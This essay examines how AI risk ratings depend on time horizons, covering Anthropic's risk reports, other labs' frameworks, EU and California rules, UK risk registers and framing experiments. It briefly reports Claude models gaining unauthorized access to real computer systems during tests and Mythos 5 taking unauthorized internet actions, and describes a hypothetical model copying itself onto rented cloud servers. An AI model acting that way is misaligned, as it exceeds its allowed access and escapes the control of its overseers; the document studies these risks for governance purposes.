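One reason is that the models and their use had changed. By July, Anthropic's staff were heavily using two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, that were stronger than February's Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software. More capable models with more access could do more damage, even if they were no more misaligned.

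Another reason is a change in what people know. Anthropic raised the rating after the cybersecurity incidents to reflect uncertainty, although The Next Web quotes the company as saying that its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. According to Claude's review of the section, which Anthropic commissioned, senior staff had argued on both sides.

AI companies can take months to discover an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, which the company had disclosed on July 30. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar cites the company's account that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after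 OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own tests.

At least one incident had therefore happened by the July 15 coverage date, but Anthropic learned of it afterwards. If the company had used only what it knew on that date, it would probably have kept the "very low" rating. The policy allows a report to include later information, with no guarantee that this information will be complete. A careful assessment would give two cutoff dates, one for the models and safeguards and one for the knowledge behind the rating.

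In August, Anthropic corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The February assessors had not considered the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers as a source of risk, The Next Web reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

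The gap was open when Anthropic published the original rating. The company had closed it by the time of the correction, but that could not change what the risk had been in February. Anthropic used a Claude model to search the exchanges. Staff then read 62 suspicious transcripts and 30 others chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that other unknown problems of this kind were now more likely. That seems right, since the gap lasted eleven months and the company's own report had missed it.

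Definitions can change too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. In May it revised the threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people make such weapons, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Someone who tracked only whether the models had crossed the threshold would miss the change in its definition.

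The wording of the ratings is even less precise. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and would lean towards "medium". He also points out that Anthropic rates one component of the misalignment risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not consistently be rated "very low".

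Outside reviewers can also find that a rating lacked support from the start. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the February rating of "very low" for automated research. This criticism of the reasoning would have applied even if neither the models nor the evidence had changed. The review appeared on May 8, a month after the update on Mythos Preview.

### Other companies, the EU Code and California's law

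OpenAI and Google DeepMind also organize their frameworks around dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It tests whether models reach "High" or "Critical" capability in each area and ties safeguards to those levels. The levels do not specify a time horizon. However, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the severe harm would be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up over years therefore meets this requirement only if no feasible remedy exists, which an assessor would have to judge before the harm had fully developed.

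Google DeepMind comes closer to stating a period. Its Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. The company sets alert thresholds below those levels, so that a test gives warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The forward period is therefore the gap between tests. To decide sensibly how low the alert thresholds should be, the company has to assume how much models might improve during that gap.

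Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must divide systemic risks into tiers based on capability and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

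This duty provides much of the information that a rating alone lacks. If a company considers its current model acceptable but expects to reach the next tier in four to ten months, a regulator knows that the current assessment may be out of date before the next six-monthly one. The Code also requires companies to describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. These are, in effect, expiry conditions. But companies send this material to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

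California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models to the state, normally every three months. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, through certain dangerous acts, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The definition sets no time period but requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so it would not cover ten incidents that each killed ten people, or a gradual change in public opinion.

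Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for much larger harms, such as those that threaten human existence or destabilize global systems, and addresses SB 53 in separate documents. So "low catastrophic risk" can refer to the risk of quite different events, even in one company's documents.

| Document | As-of date | Forward period | Update rule | Harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Coverage date, at most 30 days before publication | None | Every 3–6 months, sooner for a much more capable model | Harms short of catastrophe |
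| OpenAI, April 2025 | Date of testing | None | New tests for major new models | Gradual harms that people could remedy |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Date of testing | Until the next tests | Regular tests | Harms not tied to a listed capability |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Model's release, then each update | None for the assessment, but an estimated date for the next risk tier | At least every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Harms too small to be systemic |
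| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Model's release | None | Report with each new model; yearly review of the framework | Harms without a single large incident |

### Why a threshold needs a unit of time

Some of the capability thresholds in these documents include time. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement includes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both are speeds, so they need a unit of time. A limit on risk needs one just as much, which is why the AI Futures Project proposes a cap of 1% per month.

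Suppose a "low" risk rating means at most a 0.5% chance of catastrophe before the next report in six months. A company could correctly receive that rating in twenty consecutive reports and still run a 9.5% risk over ten years. If the limit is instead 0.5% per model, it allows a yearly risk of 0.5% for a company that releases one model a year and about 3% for one that releases six, assuming the risks are independent.

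A relative threshold has the same problem. In the February report, Anthropic says it worries most about sabotage that raises the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by 50% or more. A 50% increase adds half a percentage point to a baseline of 1%, but ten points to a baseline of 20%. The baseline depends partly on how long a period "later" covers, which the report doesn't specify.

### The case for short ratings, and what they miss

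There is a good argument for rating only existing models and rating them often. Evidence about one model doesn't transfer easily to the next. Anthropic says in the February report that its sabotage rating relies on evidence about alignment, which is very sensitive to the details of a model's final training. A ten-year rating would have to cover models whose training nobody has designed yet. Frequent ratings also give a company regular occasions to admit mistakes, as Anthropic did in August. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because they revealed so much that the company did not have to disclose.

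Ratings can also be too frequent. Anthropic used to repeat its tests every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their methods, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Outside review also takes time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight, but it still appeared 97 days after the coverage date.

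A more serious objection is that many decisions last longer than the ratings they rely on. On November 30, 108 days after publishing the August report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. The pause does not contradict the "low" ratings, which described the models of July. But anyone who had used those ratings in August to plan around the company's next models would have been applying them to models they did not cover.

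Safeguards also have a lead time, the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme for reporting such flaws. It met the goal on October 6, 2026, after about seven and a half months. That was ahead of its January 1, 2027 deadline, but longer than the six months a rating is supposed to last. If a company starts work on a safeguard only when a rating shows it is needed, the safeguard could arrive after the following rating has expired.

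Renewal works best for harms that people can undo. In the February report, Anthropic argues that it could reverse most of the damage from targeted sabotage of its safety research if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly, and a later report might well help it do so. For an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, only a rating made beforehand can help, and it needs to cover the whole period in which the consequences could occur.

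A series of ratings can miss harms that build up slowly. Suppose that a company's staff review a little less of their models' work with each new release. Each report could correctly find that the latest model had made only a small difference. After ten releases, perhaps nobody would be checking the work properly, though no single model would have caused this. Anthropic's February list includes a condition that describes the end of this process, when models do nearly all the work in a critical area of safety research and no human expert routinely reviews it in enough depth. To notice the trend earlier, an assessor would have to compare each report with the first one as well as with the one before.

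## How governments' risk registers treat AI

Unlike AI companies, the UK government publishes the period its risk ratings cover. Its National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which covers the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of it, and estimate the chance that this scenario happens at least once within a set period.

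### Two years, five years and a likelihood floor

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years, and malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks over two. The 2026 edition keeps both periods. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the period for malicious threats is shorter because they "can change much more quickly".

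Officials plot both kinds of risk on one chart, scoring likelihood from 1 (under 0.2%) to 5 (over 25%). The unequal periods make the scores harder to compare, although the government says the chart allows "like-for-like comparison". Suppose an accident and an attack each have a 1.2% chance of happening in any year. The accident scores 4 because its chance over five years is 5.9%, while the attack scores 3 because it is counted over only two years, which gives it a 2.4% chance.

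*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system, in which the classified assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The two-year limit is out of date for accidents and natural hazards. The likelihood threshold did exist but may no longer apply.

In 2021 UK officials assessed every risk over a two-year horizon, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, defended the choice to a Lords committee, saying that uncertainty about a risk's direction grows with time. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the same committee that with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer". In January 2023 a minister agreed that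 the main focus was the next five years, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2023). The register published that August adopted a five-year horizon, but only for non-malicious risks, according to Professional Security's *uk risk register digest*.

The minimum likelihood comes from older instructions for the classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. A risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack could also qualify without meeting that threshold if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. In one place, the instructions mistakenly give 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million.

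Neither the likelihood rules in the 2025 register nor the 2026 guide sets a minimum likelihood. Their lowest band is anything under 0.2%, or less than about 1 in 2,500 a year when spread over five years. The classified assessment may have a minimum that isn't in the public versions.

The older instructions also let officials set a risk aside because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it", and this rule could matter more for AI. Officials could easily exclude a danger from a model that nobody has built yet on those grounds, even if most experts thought it far more likely than 1 in 100,000.

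It is also unclear which period would suit an AI system escaping human control. With no human attacker, the escape would presumably count as an accident and be assessed over five years. But the government uses two years for terrorism because the threat changes quickly, and that reason applies at least as well to an AI escape. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute proposed a different response to rapid change, telling the Lords committee that officials should assess how quickly a risk can go from unlikely to likely, as well as the risk itself.

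### How AI became a chronic risk

The government classes AI as a chronic risk, so neither period applies to AI itself. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, whereas an acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood.

Under the older instructions, the classified assessment covered both acute and chronic risks. Officials had to describe a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a specified period, which is a sensible way to set a time horizon for a harm that accumulates. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) then put chronic risks in a short section of their own and included AI among them, though it noted that advances in AI had implications for acute risks too. The 2025 edition left out assessments of chronic risks. The government said this would make the register easier for emergency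 planners to use, and that chronic risks needed a separate process.

That process produced the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, including the impact of AI's use and capability. The government argues that the "systemic and enduring nature" of such risks makes the usual probability-based methods less effective. Each entry instead summarises the current position and explores possible futures. The government advises organisations using the analysis to consider consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond.

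For slow harms this seems reasonable, because a percentage chance within five years means very little when no single event marks the harm.

The update schedule suits AI less well, because AI changes faster than almost anything else on either list but is in the document with the slower schedule. The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could run until 2029. Meanwhile, officials can revise the list of acute risks as often as they need to.

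AI enters emergency planning indirectly, because whoever is responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. The new edition adds risks such as a "digital resilience failure", based on the global IT outage of July 2024. But none of the new or most significant risks in the guide is an emergency caused by an AI system acting on its own.

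The government's best argument for this approach is that it plans for consequences that many risks share. If an AI system shut down the electricity grid, hospitals would need the same generators as after a storm. Several witnesses to the Lords committee in 2021 wanted more planning of this kind.

### The dispute over loss of control

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Jarvis (2026), did not say whether it would. He said that the government keeps all risks in the register under review and that it already covers AI as a chronic risk. He also said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control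 scenarios. When the new edition came out in July, the accompanying guide still described AI as a chronic risk.

The government has considered these scenarios, but outside the register that emergency planners use. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap. They imagine an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. A plan for a power cut does not cover who would detect this, which agency would take charge, or what legal powers that agency would need to make the cloud company shut the model down.

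As part of a proposed planning method, the researchers also rated 13 government capabilities against a set of imagined AI crises. In biological and cyber crises, existing institutions could provide several at short notice. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, the researchers rated 12 of the 13 indispensable and judged that governments would have to prepare almost all of them in advance. These ratings are the researchers' own, with at most two per capability, so they only illustrate the problem.

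A risk register can treat AI as a chronic risk and still include AI emergencies. Climate change is also a chronic risk, yet the register has separate acute entries for heatwaves, floods and droughts. The government could likewise keep AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis and add an acute entry for loss of control. The critics seem right on this point.

However, an entry in the register would not guarantee good planning. The 2017 edition covered the next five years and rated both pandemic flu and new infectious diseases four out of five for likelihood. It allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from flu but only up to 100 from a new disease such as a coronavirus. Covid-19 arrived within the five years, and by November 2021 it was the recorded cause of 166,730 deaths in the UK. The horizon was long enough and the register listed the right kind of disease, but the scenario was far too mild.

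The House of Lords committee report *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, finds that the government "appears complacent" and that its plans mostly address one emergency at a time. It also cites the director of MI5, the domestic security service, who said that AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to biological weapons. That fits the government's view that AI worsens other risks, but it also shows why planning for each risk separately could fail. After the 2023 changes, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, asked for chronic risks to be assessed over 15 to 25 years, with extreme risks included.

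### A forecast that stopped at 2025

The government has also given an AI assessment a fixed end date. In October 2023, just before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*. It is unclear from the title whether the period includes 2025, so it could be about 14 months or 26.

The assessment covered AI that generates text, images and other content. It considered digital risks such as hacking, fraud and child abuse images, and risks to political systems and physical security. By choosing such a near date, the government left out any harm that would need much more capable models. A companion paper on frontier AI covered the period to 2030. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable systems that people failed to control, but noted that many experts thought this very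 unlikely.

One judgement, that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, was only narrowly correct. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with Claude doing 80% to 90% of the work and people stepping in at a few decision points.

The government also expected AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones, and to sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. For example, the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

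A third judgement was that people planning physical attacks could use generative AI to gather knowledge. On January 1, 2025, a US soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had used ChatGPT to research explosives. This is weak evidence of how much AI added to the danger, because it is only one case and he could probably have found the information elsewhere.

These judgements held up well for the period they covered, but readers could not safely have applied them to 2026. The earliest of the three unauthorized-access incidents involving Claude models happened in April 2026, less than four months after the latest date that period could have ended. No criminal was directing those models, so "amplifying existing risks" no longer describes the whole problem. The assessment did warn that unanticipated threats would emerge, but a reader who remembered only that AI was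 "unlikely to fully automate" hacking would have missed that warning.

### Five worlds and thirty years

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five possible worlds, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". Separate scenarios make assumptions about AI capabilities explicit and let planners consider what each scenario would require, whereas a single likelihood score combines fast and slow progress into one number.

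According to Mengesha and colleagues, every AI crisis in their collection could happen in at least two of the five worlds, though most fit "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn". They criticise the government's document because it describes possible worlds but not what the state would need to be able to do in them.

Five years from the July 2026 register is July 2031, so all five worlds fall within the period that the government already uses for accidents. The register could therefore include a fast take-off without a longer horizon. It omits loss of control because of how the government classifies AI, and lengthening the period to ten or twenty years would not change that.

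The United States has tried a much longer period. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 called for expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and a forecast of how that risk would change over the next ten years. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the resulting assessment for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. The assessment covered AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

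RAND considered how AI could worsen other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and how AI could itself destabilize societies or leave people without control over their future. This is broader than the UK's treatment, and RAND did not have to label the risk acute or chronic. But a 30-year estimate of AI risk depends almost entirely on how capable AI is assumed to become, while estimating the risk from supervolcanoes requires no such assumption.

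The Act requires a new assessment only every ten years. That is often enough for supervolcanoes but not for AI, since ChatGPT has existed for less than half that time.

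## What surveys and experiments show about horizons and judgement

The British and American governments assess AI over different periods, but they also use different methods, so comparing their assessments can't isolate the period's effect on judgement. A survey that asks the same people about two periods comes closer. In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th of 33 global risks over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

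### The World Economic Forum's two rankings

The World Economic Forum surveyed its network between August 12 and September 22, 2025, and kept 1,302 of the 1,564 responses. Business people made up 38% of the sample and academics 24%, and 37% of respondents lived in Europe. The Forum calls the respondents leaders and experts, but an expert on debt or fisheries may know little about AI.

For each risk, the Forum asked respondents to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" over a two-year and a ten-year period, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). It then ranked the risks by average score. A total of 1,105 people gave at least one severity rating. The average for AI was 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten. In a separate question, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

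| Risk | Rank for 2026 (pick one) | Rank over two years (severity) | Rank over ten years (severity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 21 | 26 | 2 |
| Extreme weather | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and the like) | 1 | 1 | 19 |

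AI's severity score rose 1.78 points on a seven-point scale, which is a large change. Its jump of 25 places makes the change look even larger, because the average scores are close together. Over ten years, AI ranked 5th with a score of 5.28 and geoeconomic confrontation ranked 19th with 4.57. That is a gap of 0.71 points across fourteen places, or about a twentieth of a point per place. AI rose the most places, but the severity score for biodiversity loss, which climbed one place fewer, worsened the most.

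The ranking also doesn't measure probability. The World Economic Forum did not ask respondents how likely AI harm was, so those who expected a small chance of an enormous disaster had to decide for themselves what "likely impact" meant. The Forum says in its preface that the report "does not offer predictions", so 5th place is not a forecast that AI will do serious damage by 2036.

Respondents may not even have been rating a ten-year activity period. A risk's total harm over ten years can't be smaller than its total over the first two, yet the severity score for geoeconomic confrontation fell between the two-year and the ten-year question. Many respondents must have been comparing how bad things would be around 2028 with how bad they would be around 2036, or thinking of a yearly average. The Forum encourages this reading by labelling the periods "to 2028" and "to 2036", although two years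 from the date of the survey would end in 2027.

What respondents meant by AI is just as uncertain. The World Economic Forum's definition covers intended and unintended harm from "advances in AI and related technological capabilities" to people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. It doesn't specify how capable the AI is, so one respondent could have imagined a slightly better chatbot and another a system that runs companies by itself. The list also includes, as separate risks, harms that AI can cause or worsen. The Forum suggests that AI ranked 30th over two years because respondents saw its harms as distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, some of the near-term concern about AI was counted under "misinformation", which ranked 2nd.

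AI ranked 8th for 2026, but it should have ranked lower for 2026 than for any later period if people saw AI harm as worse the further ahead they looked. The form of the question probably explains this. Asking people to pick one risk favours a risk that a few of them fear above all others, and 4% of respondents, around 50 people, were enough for 8th place. An average severity score also counts everyone who thinks the risk is minor. Part of the difference between two rankings can therefore come from the question, even when the period appears to explain it.

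Some ranks change a lot between editions even when the period stays the same. AI's ten-year rank has been stable (it was 6th in the previous edition), but crime and illicit economic activity dropped 14 places on the ten-year list in a single year. On the two-year list, critical change to Earth systems fell seven places and geoeconomic confrontation rose eight, after a year of disputes over trade. Respondents seem to have moved environmental dangers down the two-year list because other risks had become more urgent. Half of the top ten risks on the ten-year list are still environmental.

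The survey closed in September 2025, so respondents gave their two-year scores before any of the AI incidents of 2026.

### Surveys with one period, or none

The Forum also runs a survey of business leaders that uses only a two-year period. Between March and June 2025, over 11,000 executives in 116 economies chose from a list of 34 risks the five most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country. AI ranked first in three economies, including Germany, and in the top five in 20, or about one in six. In the global survey, it ranked 30th over the same two years. The executives were judging their own countries rather than the world, and the question covered likelihood as well as impact. Those differences were enough to move AI from near the bottom of the global list to among the leading concerns in several economies, even though both rankings covered two years.

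The best-known expert estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe has no time period attached. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers whose median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. People now call such estimates "p(doom)". The 5% assumes that human-level AI is built, so calculating a ten-year risk also requires the probability that it arrives within ten years. If that probability were 20%, the ten-year risk from this source would be at most 1% (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01), and less if extinction could come after the ten years.

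Experts may also have different harms in mind when they answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that people trace it to rogue AI and overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another wrote that the pressing current risk was companies using AI unethically, and a third that the biggest risk was people ruling out catastrophe. Two of these experts could give the same probability while having different dangers and timescales in mind.

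None of these surveys and experiments measure how experts' rankings would change if only the time horizon changed. The Forum's global survey comes closest, but most of its respondents were not AI specialists. A better test would give AI researchers the same list of harms and the same stated level of AI capability, then randomly assign half of them a two-year horizon and half a ten-year one.

### One trip or forty thousand

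Psychologists have run that kind of test on more familiar dangers. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried to explain why so few Americans wore seat belts despite knowing that they worked. They estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Each safe trip also made buckling up seem like wasted effort to drivers. But for an American who took 800 trips a year for fifty years, or 40,000 in total, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury about 33%.

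The researchers showed these figures to 79 people, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in a university newspaper. One group saw the odds per trip and the other saw the odds over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the per-trip group, 4 of 41 people (10%) thought the information would change their use of seat belts. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear them more. A law requiring belts or air bags had the support of 54% of the per-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group.

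The groups were given different advice as well as different periods. The per-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group that wearing them was "quite important". Some people may have followed the advice and ignored the numbers. The study also recorded what people expected to do without checking whether they did it. Slovic and colleagues called the study exploratory, and it supports little more than tentative conclusions.

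An earlier, better-controlled experiment suggests why the period might matter. People playing a farm management game could pay a $500 premium to insure against each of five hazards, all with the same expected loss of $495. Only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm, but 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. People seem to ignore a danger when its probability is small enough, almost regardless of how large the loss would be. Stating the probability over a longer period can raise it above that threshold without changing the danger.

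Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found the same pattern for floods. In two of their three studies, people given flood information for a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger. This finding is about perception, and people can feel more threatened without acting on it.

### What people pay for

In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) tested whether the period over which a risk is stated changes what people do when money is at stake. "Broad bracketing" means stating the probability of a loss over many years at once. In six online experiments, participants received a sum of money and chose between paying a small certain cost and risking a much larger loss, which had a 1% chance per round in the first five experiments. In most of the experiments, the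 cost was an insurance premium and the loss came from a flood. One participant in a hundred, chosen at random, played for real money, with up to $95 at stake in most of the experiments.

In the first flood experiment, about 62% of people shown the yearly flood chance of 1% bought insurance in the first round. The share was 15 percentage points higher among those shown the equivalent 26% chance over 30 years. This gap barely narrowed over fifteen rounds in which people saw whether a flood had happened, although earlier research had suggested that they would come to rely on experience instead of the printed probability. The gap was smaller, at about 6 points, among people in flood-prone counties, 72% of whom bought insurance even when shown only the yearly chance.

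The fifth experiment compared five periods, all describing the same 1% yearly risk.

| Period shown | Chance of at least one flood | Bought insurance in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 56% |
| 5 years | 5% | 70% |
| 10 years | 10% | 72% |
| 30 years | 26% | 73% |
| 200 years | 87% | 72% |

Nearly all of the effect came from lengthening the period from one year to five, which raised purchases by 14 points. Chaudhry and colleagues found no reliable difference among the four longer periods, even though the stated probability rose from 5% to 87% across them.

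The sixth experiment, which varied the probability and the period separately, helps to explain why. Some people saw an 87% chance over ten years and others an 87% chance over 200. At ten years, raising the stated probability from 1% to 87% increased predicted purchases by about 34 points. At 200 years, the increase was half that. People therefore take some account of the period, but not nearly enough. An 87% chance over ten years is equivalent to about 18% a year, and over 200 years to about 1% a year. The fitted model predicts that roughly 80% of people would buy insurance against the first risk and 60% against the second, although the first is about eighteen times higher per year.

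A longer period makes people more cautious, whether or not the extra caution is worth its cost. In most of the experiments the premium equalled the expected loss, so buying and not buying were both reasonable. In the third experiment, some participants faced a premium of nearly three times the expected loss, and the longer period raised purchases by about as much as it did at the fair price. The experiments therefore don't quite show that longer periods produce better decisions, even though longer periods counteract a known tendency to ignore rare disasters.

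Showing both periods had an intermediate effect. In the flood-prone sample, people who saw the one-year and 30-year figures bought insurance 3 points more often than those who saw only the one-year figure, and 2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. The second difference disappeared when Chaudhry and colleagues controlled for personal characteristics such as age and income. An assessor who gives both figures at least avoids using the choice of period to decide how worried the reader should be.

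Judging by the flood experiments, a legislator would find the proposed cap on each AI company's risk more alarming if it were stated as 11% a year than as 1% a month, though the policy is the same. Chaudhry and colleagues also noticed that some participants who had seen a five-year or ten-year probability stopped buying insurance right after round five or ten, as if the danger had passed. Readers of an AI rating could make the same mistake when its period ends without an accident.

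None of these experiments involved AI. In the first five, the risk per round stayed at 1%, so the longer period added no information and the framing effect is easy to identify. With AI systems that keep improving, a ten-year figure may be higher than a one-year figure partly because forecasters expect the yearly hazard to grow. A reader who is more worried by the ten-year figure may be responding to the framing, to a real change in the forecast, or to both. Chaudhry and colleagues raise a related concern that people may trust a stated probability of flooding less if they expect climate change to alter it.

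Adding up a harm's probability over more years can make people more concerned, but placing the harm further away can make them less so. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about human extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when messages describe harms close at hand, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Those harms differ from extinction in kind as well as in timing, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of distance. It does suggest that assessors can't rely on a large cumulative probability alone to get the public to act on a ten-year risk.

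### Do distant risks crowd out present ones?

A long time horizon might draw people's attention away from harms that AI is already doing, and many critics of talk about AI catastrophe believe that it does. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they wrote.

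The argument is strongest when applied to institutions. A regulator has limited staff, and a parliament can pass only a limited number of laws each year. Spending that time on systems that don't exist leaves less for biased decisions, fake pornography and lost jobs, which people can document now. AI companies may benefit, because a debate about hypothetical future systems threatens their current products less. The people harmed now also tend to have less influence over the agenda. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this case for poorer countries, and accuses wealthy ones of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

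One reply is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention, and the less evidence we should demand before preparing for it. *Big bang, low bar* takes its title from this idea. The Lords committee accepted part of it. The committee considered catastrophic risks less likely, but said nobody could rule them out and noted the lack of early-warning signs.

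The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* offers another reply, arguing that one worry about AI generally doesn't displace another, though it allows that people sometimes try to play one off against the other. Outside testing, incident reports and officials who understand the technology are useful against both fraud this year and loss of control later, so someone who becomes worried about either has a reason to support all three.

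Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about attention in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms and the third's were about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

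The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

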